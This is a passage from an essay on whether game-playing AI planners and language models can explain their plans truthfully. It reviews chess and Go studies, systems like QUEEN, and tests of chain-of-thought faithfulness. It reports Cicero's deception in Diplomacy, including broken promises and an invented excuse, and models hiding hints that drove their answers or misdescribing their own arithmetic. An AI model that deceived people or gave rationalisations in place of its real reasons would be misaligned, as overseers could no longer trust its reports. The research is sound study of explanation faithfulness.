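The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues rebuilt each concept vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, and again from the main directions for AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter is fairly rough because it compares what AlphaZero and grandmasters play, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it as too risky.

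In one example of such a concept, Black's king is on f8 with weakened defences, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and starts to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This reduces the pressure on Black's king, and the plan is slow enough for Black to prepare for it. According to Schut and colleagues, it is nevertheless the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

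They describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that a label of this kind oversimplifies it. The label wouldn't satisfy the club player who asks why the rook capture is worse, because no one could use it to decide when to manoeuvre and when to attack. The method produces a vector, a set of positions and the lines of play that go with them, and a reader has to work out the reason from those lines.

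### The test on four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then tried to learn the concepts. The published paper doesn't name them, but Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blogger's review of the preprint, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues wanted players this strong because they thought people at the edge of human knowledge might be able to learn ideas just beyond it.

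Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four positions for each. In the first phase, they chose a move in every position without help. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the lines from its search. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers divided the positions between the first and third phases at random, and never told the players which concept a position belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

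| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). The paper gives the fourth player's gain as six points, which doesn't match the scores printed beside it. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), has that player going from 38% to 44%, and 44% would be seven correct out of 16.

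The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put that gain about seven standard errors from zero. But 0.12 looks too small if it is based on how much the gains varied between concepts. Even if the net gain of 11 correct answers were spread as evenly as possible over eight improvements, three ties and two losses, the standard error would be about 0.32. The average gain would then be 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still unlikely to be luck but much less certain.

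A bigger problem is that the study describes no comparison group of players. The third set of positions may have been a little easier. The players may also have noticed in the second phase that AlphaZero's answers were usually strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players this experienced look for unusual ideas anyway. A change of approach might have produced the first player's jump from none to five, whether or not the player had learned any particular concept.

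The team did make this kind of comparison when it taught the student networks. Some students learned from a concept's examples and others from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Those that learned from the concept's examples did better on both new examples of the concept and random positions, so the examples were good general training as well as lessons in one idea. The same could easily be true for people. If two of the grandmasters had studied random AlphaZero positions instead, their scores would have given some indication of how much of the gain came from the concepts.

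The *Lichess* blogger questioned instead whether the players had lacked the concepts in the first place. In one of the positions, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. If Black attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop goes to e3 after all, and the only difference is the position of Black's pawn. In one line AlphaZero then gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which is nine points of material for six by the usual count. White is better after this trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

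Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses. The blogger suggests that they often see an idea like this but reject it because they miss a critical move or weigh the idea wrongly against others. In that case, AlphaZero found the bishop move because it calculates better, and there was no missing concept to teach. Someone could test this by showing players the critical line after each candidate move, including the natural one, without saying which move AlphaZero prefers. If they then chose AlphaZero's move without any teaching, their problem had been calculation.

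The explanation with the h-pawn also came from people. Schut and colleagues wrote it after studying AlphaZero's lines, and the blogger added that Black's usual plan of pushing a pawn to f5 is weaker once the h-pawn is on h6. To learn more about the concept behind the bishop move, the team compared the concept's vector with vectors for known human ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They admit it isn't clear why this position and their other example belong to the same concept in AlphaZero.

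The researchers had chosen to teach with lines of play because these avoid the ways written explanations can fail. The study gives some evidence that people can understand part of what AlphaZero foresees if someone selects the right examples. But it does not show whether the players chose moves for the same reasons as AlphaZero. A player who found the queen move to c1 was marked correct whether they had understood the regrouping plan or had only begun to distrust obvious attacks.

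### Professional play after AlphaGo

The four grandmasters had limited time and couldn't ask AlphaZero anything. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see from its replies why their ideas fail. Professional Go players have been able to do this for years.

In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo had calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Strong Go programs became publicly available in 2017, and serious players now routinely study with them.

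In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for the effects of superhuman programs in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used one such program to estimate a player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. The professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

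A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the programs caused the improvement, but other studies of Go make it likely. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises two of them. In one, the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at about two points above its earlier level, with the largest gains among younger players. In the other, players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The players weren't assigned at random, but those in the army serve as a comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacks.

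It is harder to determine whether the players grasped ideas or copied moves. Shin and colleagues found more novelty, but a move that is new in human games may be one that a player memorised from a program. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the increase as innovation in the opening, where memorised moves are most useful. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have also matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. That could happen whether players copied the program's moves or understood why they are good.

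Improved play in positions that players couldn't have prepared for would be better evidence of understanding. Go games soon reach positions that have never occurred before. If players make better moves in those positions too, they must have learned something more general than a list of moves, though they may still be unable to put it into words.

The records for chess are less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players, including the top 20 players between 1985 and 2021. The players' decisions improved steadily, and the arrival of engines based on neural networks made no significant difference to the best players. (The paper's introduction describes a marked improvement in the late 2010s, which contradicts its abstract.) Yet Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of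 style". Both could be true, because a player can adopt new ideas without making better decisions on average.

Chess also had less room for a sudden improvement than Go. The best chess players had been training with engines at least as strong as they were since around 2000, whereas Go professionals went from having no such program to having one far stronger than they were. Chess players learned from AlphaZero mostly by studying its published games. DeepMind released ten in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. From 2018, players could also study with Leela Chess Zero.

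Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta are more confident that AlphaZero spread ideas. They treated its appearance as a shock from outside human chess and looked for its effect on what people did next. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they claim the first causal evidence that a self-taught AI affected how people produce ideas. Their design should be able to show that new ideas spread after AlphaZero appeared, but a player can adopt an idea from published games without knowing AlphaZero's reason for it, or any good reason.

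How long a lesson lasts may depend on whether people know the reason for it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports an experiment in which people solved a planning task in chains, each seeing how the previous player had solved it. In some chains, one player was an algorithm that was good at finding solutions people tended to avoid. The people directly after it did better, but the improvement soon disappeared as later players fell back on human habits. Go professionals have an advantage over these participants because they can consult the program again whenever they forget what it would play.

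## Planners built or trained to explain themselves

A Go professional who consults a program gets a move, an estimate of the winning chances and a line of play, but has to work out the reasons alone. Several groups have tried to build systems that also give the reasons. Their results bear directly on what Christiano asked Soares in 2022, whether it would be hard to train something like AlphaZero to explain the consequences of its actions.

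Getting a planner to produce sentences turned out to be easy, but connecting those sentences to its choices is harder. The attempts differ mainly in how they make that connection.

### Words learned from human commentary

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) generated explanations for the actions of a program that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross the screen without hitting obstacles. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which produced 225 remarks matched to actions. The researchers turned these remarks into rules for generating similar sentences. They then trained a translation network to produce a suitable sentence from an action and the situations before and after it. On new examples, the network produced the right type of sentence 69–80% of the time, compared with 17–20% for always choosing the most common type.

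"Right" here means that the sentence fitted rules written to imitate human players. The network received no information about why the program had moved. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) describes a later version in which the player stores a learned value for each action, and a separate network writes the sentences from the state of the game, the latest action and the number of lives left. If two programs waited at the same spot, one because it predicted a collision and the other because of a bug, that separate network would give both the same explanation.

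Ehsan and colleagues defined a rationalisation as the explanation a person would probably have given for the same behaviour, and said it need not reflect how the program decided. To test whether people liked rationalisations, they had 53 adults watch three robots fetch food in a reskinned version of the game. One robot gave rationalisations, one announced its actions and one printed utility values. The rationalising robot was ranked first most often, and one participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". The robot that printed utility values was ranked last most often. All three robots behaved identically, so the rationalising robot's popularity is no evidence that its reasons were true.

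Chess offered far more human commentary to learn from. *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues, 2018) collected comments on about 298,000 moves from an online forum where players annotate their own games. Some of these comments explain plans well. In one, from the paper's appendix, a player considers two replies by the opponent. If the opponent captures on c3, the player's queen recaptures. If the opponent defends with a bishop, the player gives a line of six moves that wins a rook.

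Jhamtani and colleagues left out comments about plans and reasons, which made up about 31% of the sentences, along with two other categories, because they varied too much for a model to learn to reproduce accurately. Their network learned to describe moves, judge their quality and compare them with alternatives. Its inputs were the pieces involved, the immediate threats and Stockfish's score. It could therefore mention an attack on the queen, but it had no line of play it could use to explain the attack's purpose.

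In a test on plain descriptions of moves, judges marked 68% of the comments from the most accurate version of the network as correct, compared with 70% of the human comments. They rated the network's English 4.5 out of 5 for fluency and the human comments 4.0. Template sentences with blanks for the piece and square scored higher than both, at 92% correct and 4.7 for fluency, so fluency was a poor guide to how much a commentator understood.

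### Explanations drawn from the search and from concepts

Baier and Kaisers argue in *Explainable Search* that a program that acts without searching no longer has the reasons for its choices once it finishes learning. At most, it has a higher value for one action than for another. A search tree still contains the futures the program compared, so an explanation can refer to them.

The tools that Baier and Kaisers built for Connect Four and Breakthrough answer questions about a finished search and also let the user change the search. A user can tell the program to run more simulations of a neglected move, or to assume a particular reply by the opponent and search again. The program then reports whether its recommendation has changed and compares the two results.

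In the three-move example from AlphaZero's search, a user who asked for more simulations of the second move would have learned that about 30 more reversed the choice. A commentator could not have guessed this useful fact from the board.

The tools can't yet explain why the search neglected a branch or when its top-ranked move changed. Baier and Kaisers left user studies to future work, so their paper doesn't show whether the explanations help people.

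In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the missing vocabulary. They took 21 chess concepts from Stockfish 8, such as king safety and passed pawns, and found a vector for each in the last layer of a Leela network. For a given move, they measured how much each concept's score changed. They then gave the language model GPT-4o the concepts whose scores changed most, along with the engine's evaluation, and it wrote a comment.

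Five strong club players rated comments on 50 moves. The first three rows below use a scale from 0 to 1, and the other rows give the share of comments with each kind of error.

| Measure | GPT-4o alone | With engine's evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Illegal move or missing piece | 46% | 28% | 20% |
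| Misjudged immediate tactics | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Misjudged long-term advantage | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong verdict on the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

Human players' comments scored 0.62 for correctness and 0.30 for completeness, so the full system was about as accurate as the players and more thorough. The concepts improved the comments by reducing simple errors, but they didn't reduce mistakes about long-term advantages, which someone asking about AlphaZero's bishop on g5 would need explained. The raters agreed moderately well about correctness and much less about the other qualities.

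The moves in this study also came from people's games, so the system was explaining moves that Leela hadn't chosen. A rise in a concept score after a move shows how the move changed Leela's internal representation of the position, but not whether Leela would have played the move, or would have played it because of that concept. This may not matter for teaching club players, although Kim and colleagues had experts judge the comments and did not test whether beginners learned from them.

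### Expected outcomes learned alongside values

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted to find out which future events a program expected when it learned to prefer an action. They started from Q-learning, a standard method in which the program stores a value Q(s,a) for taking action a in state s. The value estimates the total reward from then on. When an action earns a reward r and leads to state s′, the program makes this update:

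Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The learning rate α controls how far the old value moves, and γ controls how much later rewards count. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Suppose a delivery program leaves a depot, reaches a junction and turns towards either the market or the harbour. A delivery to either place earns 2, and nothing else earns anything. With γ = 1, a fully trained program gives a value of 2 to leaving the depot and to each turn at the junction. If one copy of the program always breaks the tie in favour of the market and another in favour of the harbour, they will make different deliveries but have identical values, so nobody could tell from the values alone which delivery a copy will make.

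Yau and colleagues use a similar two-path example to prove that when several policies are equally good, no method can, in general, recover a program's intended outcomes afterwards from its values. A single number for the expected reward doesn't record how the program expects to get it.

Their remedy is to record the outcomes during learning. Alongside each value, the program keeps a belief map, H(s,a), which lists how often it expects to take each action in each state from then on. It updates the map with almost the same rule:

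H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γ·H(s′,a\*) − H(s,a)]

Here 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest value in the next state. The rule adds up expected visits the way Q-learning adds up expected rewards.

The table follows the copy that prefers the market, with α = 0.5 and everything starting at zero. The program updates once after each step of a trip.

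| Trips completed | Value of leaving the depot | Market deliveries expected on leaving | Deliveries × reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Very many | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second and fourth columns always agree, and Yau and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the values and the map both start at zero, and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying each entry in the map by its reward and adding the results gives exactly Q(s,a) at every stage of learning. The other copy would have a 1 for the harbour instead, so comparing the maps distinguishes the two copies.

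The map can also reveal a mistaken expectation. In blackjack, the researchers compared a well-trained program with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of experience. The second program stopped too early because, as its map showed, it overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card. In a taxi game, they compared the maps for the best and second-best actions and found two different routes that were equally good, an example of the ambiguity in their proof.

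The proof is less discouraging for AlphaZero because it assumes access to the values alone. AlphaZero also has the rules of chess and can search ahead to see where its moves lead. The value at the end of each branch is still ambiguous, since 0.5 could stand for many different futures. The proof also doesn't cover the network's internal activations, which may contain more information than its outputs. Jenner and colleagues decoded a future move from Leela's activations, although nobody had trained Leela to report one.

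The size of the maps is a bigger obstacle. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 state-action pairs. Each pair needs its own belief map with an entry for every pair, so a full set has nine million entries. Chess has far too many positions for this. A neural network can learn an approximate map, but the guarantee no longer holds because the network starts with random settings.

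Yau and colleagues suggest recording concepts instead of states, so that a program could explain a chess move as leading to a pinned knight. This may be the most direct way to let AlphaZero explain the consequences of its moves. Its developers could give the network a third output, alongside policy and value, and train it during self-play to predict how long Black's queen will stay trapped. Before the bishop moved to g5, a good prediction would have been about fourteen moves.

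The consistency theorem would give such an output little of its usual protection. In chess, the only reward is the result of the game, so multiplying the map by the rewards would check only the predicted result. The map could be completely wrong about trapped queens and still agree with the value.

A belief map also wouldn't separate what the program was aiming for from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for this. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would have made that other action just as good for the agent. A robot surgeon whose patient dies in an operation didn't intend the death, because guaranteeing the death would not have made refusing to operate just as good. For the bishop move, the test is whether a quiet retreat would have been as good for White if it had also trapped the queen. The belief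 map does identify outcomes worth testing this way.

### Cicero, a planner whose messages start from its plan

The belief map is a separate record that doesn't affect the planner's choices. Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, instead uses its plan as an input to the messages it writes. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time.

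Cicero's planning component predicted what the other players would do, then chose moves for Cicero and moves to propose to the player it was talking to. A language model then wrote a message to fit both sets of moves, and filters discarded messages that made no sense or conflicted with the plan. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was more than double that of its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

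This connects what a planner predicts to what it reports, but it passes on only the moves, not the reasons for them. When Cicero argued that a proposal would benefit an ally, the argument came from a language model trained on human players' messages, and it might have had little to do with the calculation that selected the move.

Meta designed Cicero's messages to match the moves it planned at the time of writing. But Cicero could plan again after sending a message, and nothing required it to keep its promises. In 2023, Peter Park and colleagues collected cases that they described as deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England it would help defend against any invasion there. In another, a fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.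 The plan contained nothing about the fault, so the language model generated the sort of excuse a person would give.

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games with Cicero in 2024. It consistently outplayed people, but the researchers attributed this to its strategy and found it weak at persuasion and deception. Its success is therefore stronger evidence of how well it plans than of how well it communicates.

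### Language models that play chess and give reasons

A language model that chooses its own moves might avoid the gap between planning and explaining, since the same system does both. Until recently, such models were poor at chess. *ChessArena* (2025) had language models play one another and found substantial room for improvement in their strategic reasoning. Its team got much better results from a small model after training it on chess.

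In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual training, reinforcement learning, doesn't work well because it rewards correct answers, and a model that almost never finds the right move has almost nothing to learn from. They first trained their model, C1, on written solutions to about 40,000 puzzles. Stockfish found the best line for each puzzle, and the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote a few sentences of reasoning that led to it. They instructed Gemini to reason as if it did not know the answer and never to reveal that it did.

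C1 then trained on about 40,000 more puzzles, receiving a reward only when its final move matched Stockfish's. Before training, the underlying model solved almost none of the 900 test puzzles. C1 solved 48.1%, more than the 40.8% solved by the model that wrote its earlier training text, but well below GPT-5's 76.7%. C1 used about 180 tokens (words or parts of words) per puzzle, while GPT-5 used about 12,000.

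Tang and colleagues claim too much when they describe C1's explanations as faithful and say that their method captures the full reasoning process of an expert system. Stockfish finds its best line by searching through a great many alternatives. The explanations of that line are rationalisations, written by a model that had already seen the answer and wrote as if it were discovering it.

C1 itself doesn't see the answer, and it writes its reasoning before its move, so the reasoning may help it choose. But the reward doesn't ensure this, because C1 gets the same reward for the right move whether the reason it wrote is true or false. Tang and colleagues use the accuracy of the first move as a stand-in for the quality of the reasoning, but a solver can find a winning sacrifice for bad reasons.

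The strongest attempt so far is QUEEN, which Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen introduced in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026). It joins a Leela network, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, to a general-purpose language model with about three billion parameters. New connections let the language model use the activations of every layer in Leela, including the middle layers, where other researchers have found some concepts easiest to read.

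The team first trained only these connections, along with new symbols for the squares and pieces, and left both networks unchanged. They used questions that a program could answer. Early questions were about which pieces stood on a file or could give check. Later ones were similar, but about the position after up to eight further moves. In effect, the language model learned to use Leela's activity to describe a board and the positions that could follow.

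GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger language model from OpenAI, then supplied explanations of 15,000 positions as examples of the format. The model copied the format fluently but often recommended bad or illegal moves. To improve it, Bhaskar and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's trick of training a network on the results of its own search. In minimax search, the value of a position comes from the positions one move later:

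v(s) = max over a of −v(sₐ)

Here sₐ is the position after move a, and the minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. QUEEN does something similar with text. The model explains the positions after its most promising moves, then combines these explanations into one for the current position, covering why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. The team then trains the model to produce the combined explanation directly, and repeats the process.

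After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697 on the website Lichess's scale for fast games. On that scale, the median grandmaster is rated 2730, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol 2071. With a lead of 626 points over GPT-5.6-Sol, QUEEN would be expected to score about 97% of the points in games between them. This is an impressive result for such a small system, given how badly language models played chess a year earlier.

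QUEEN's output contains most of what the club player wanted from AlphaZero. In one published example, Black promotes a pawn to a queen with check. The output gives White's best reply, which is to capture the new queen with the king, after which Black's king captures a rook. It also lists two other promising moves and describes the expected ending, with Black a rook and a pawn ahead.

To judge such explanations, Bhaskar and colleagues use playing strength to measure whether the recommended moves are good, tactical puzzles to measure whether the lines of play support those moves, and a language model to rate how coherent the text is. QUEEN made fewer mistakes on the puzzles than any system they compared it with, and its text was rated nearly as coherent as GPT-5.6-Sol's. These results are decent evidence that QUEEN reports real consequences, at least in the short forcing lines that puzzles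 require.

None of the three measures tests whether the stated reasons caused the move. In the published example, QUEEN names its move first and then gives the consequences. Those later sentences can't have influenced the choice, although the activity that produced them might have. The training method doesn't settle the question either. During training, the reasons come from examining the positions that follow each move, but the finished model writes its explanation without that step. It could be taking a good move straight from Leela's last layers and adding the kind of text that usually accompanies such moves.

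Leela's internal activity could also mislead a language model connected to it. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's middle layers sometimes contain a winning line that later layers override. A language model connected to all the layers might describe the winning line while recommending the quiet move that replaced it, or it might recover the winning move. Researchers could test this by disrupting Leela's activity for the square of a future move, as Jenner and colleagues did, and checking whether QUEEN's move and explanation change together.

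### What legible reasoning costs

Training a system to give reasons that people can check may make it worse at its main task. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a language model only to get the right answers to school maths problems made its written solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those from a less heavily trained model.

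The team then set up a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover had to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in some rounds and wrong ones in others. This training kept the correct solutions about as easy for people to check as before, but it improved the prover's accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

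Half the improvement is a lot to lose, but the figure comes from one method and one kind of problem, and a maths solution isn't a plan. In maths, the written working is also part of how the model reaches its answer, so restricting it also restricts the model's thinking. AlphaZero doesn't think in sentences, so its developers could avoid this loss by adding a separate component to produce the explanations, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with Leela.

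Separating the planner from the explainer protects the planner's strength but weakens the claim that the explanation is the planner's own. QUEEN recommends its own moves, and its rating of 2697 is slightly below the median grandmaster's, while the network inside it, which doesn't explain its moves, plays at a nearly superhuman level. Leela is still the better choice for finding the best move. If QUEEN is then used to explain that move, the explanation comes from a weaker player that might have chosen a different one.

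### How far Christiano's expectation is met

Christiano saw nothing in AlphaZero's kind of planning that would make its consequences hard to put into words, and QUEEN supports him. In QUEEN, a small university team connected an AlphaZero-type network to an ordinary language model, and the combined system states the moves it expects, its assessment of the outcome and the alternatives. If the inability to explain plans were as fundamental as some readings of Yudkowsky suggest, the system should have produced fluent nonsense or played hopelessly. The first version did roughly that, but seven rounds of training largely fixed it.

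The team had help that wouldn't be available for most plans outside games. A program could check every answer about the board, and Stockfish could identify mistakes in the recommended moves. Chess also has a large shared vocabulary, which GPT-5.6-Sol had already learned.

Soares could fairly reply that QUEEN explains about as well as it plays. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that weak play limits the value of an explanation, and their training improves play and explanation together. Soares and Christiano both tied explaining to understanding, so a system that explains grandmaster-level moves at grandmaster level doesn't decide between their views. The harder case is a move that no grandmaster would find, because the planner is then stronger than any person or system that can discuss the move.

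AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 would make a good test. Researchers could ask QUEEN to explain the move, then to predict whether a Leela engine that gives no explanations would still play it if Black's queen had an escape square. If QUEEN's explanation mentioned the trapped queen and its prediction was right, it would be doing what Christiano expected for a planner stronger than itself.

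## Tests of what language models say about their own plans

A language model will nearly always give a reason for a plan if asked, but it is hard to check whether the reason is true, because nobody knows in advance what led a large network to its answer. Researchers have deliberately influenced a model's answer and checked whether its explanation mentioned the influence, compared a model's explanation with the computation inside its network, and tested whether a model can describe itself more accurately than an outside observer could. Most of these experiments use short questions instead of plans, so their results apply only indirectly to planning.

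### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a supposed expert's preferred answer. The cues swayed language models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. The method resembles moving a pawn to give Black's queen an escape square, in that researchers change one thing and see whether the answer changes too. If it does, that thing is one of the causes of the answer.

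Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought while working towards an answer. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did.

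In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all favouring the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed that answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases. The rates for individual models were between 40% and 90%.

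DeepSeek-R1 took part in both studies, and its rate was 39% in one and 75% in the other. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. The judge for the main results was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a procedure that searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods gave very different results for some hints:

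| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 36% | 69% |
| A professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 70% | 60% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| A stolen answer key | 79% | 88% |

The word search found that nearly every chain of thought that followed the professor's opinion also mentioned the professor. In almost half of these cases, though, Claude did not rate the reasoning as relying on that opinion. A model can mention that an expert favours B and then present B as its own conclusion, without telling the reader that the expert's opinion determined the answer.

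People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 88% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are short, so the models may just be summarising.

Some explanations that don't mention the hint may also be accurate. Young asked each question once in each condition, so a model could have switched to the hinted answer by chance. And *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model look harder for reasons to choose B, and it finds one that settles the question. An explanation that gives only that reason is incomplete, but it isn't a rationalisation,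 because the reason did produce the answer.

A hint test can show that an explanation left out something important, but not that the explanation is complete. An explanation that cites the professor as a reason for the answer may still leave out influences that the testers didn't plant.

### A rhyme chosen in advance and a sum described wrongly

Before researchers can compare an explanation with the computation behind a choice, they have to work out what that computation was. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attempted this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute network to imitate parts of the model using about 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable idea. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how some features activated others, then changed the corresponding activity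 in the original model to test whether the graph had predicted the effect.

In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, although it writes one word at a time and could have improvised the line and chosen a rhyme only at the end.

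To test whether these features affected how the line ended, the researchers suppressed them at the line break and added a feature for "green". The model became likely to end its line with "green". The same change had no effect at any other point in the poem. They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

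The planned ending also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features strengthened features that favour comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. So the model wrote "like" partly because it would lead to "rabbit", much as Leela's knight sacrifice on g6 depended on a rook reaching h4.

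This experiment found a plan without testing the model's report of it. A faithful answer to the question of why the model wrote "like" would have to mention the rhyme. A model could easily reply that a comparison makes the hunger more vivid, which would satisfy most readers and miss the cause that the researchers had found. (They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.)

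The researchers did test the model's account of its own working in a simpler case. When asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, the model answered 95. According to the graph, one group of features estimated that the answer was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

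Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process that nobody designed. Its answer is a rationalisation, like the *Frogger* robot's remarks, but it is partly right because the model did combine 6 and 9. The model then used a rough estimate where a person working on paper would carry.

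The model gave this explanation after answering. If it had written out the ones and the tens first, those steps might have produced the answer, and almost the same explanation would then have been faithful.

Neither case shows how often models plan ahead or misreport their methods. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

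### What a model could put into words

The addition case raises the question of which parts of a model's internal activity it could report even if it tried. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to find them, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the words that the model produces then or later. For layer ℓ, it computes this average:

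J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ for those at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how strongly the activations at layer ℓ affect those at the last layer. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts, then use the model's own output step to turn the result into a ranked list of words. Averaging helps to separate words the model is about to write from ideas it could mention if the subject came up.

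When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. When they suppressed the activity that the lens identifies, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features were not part of that activity.

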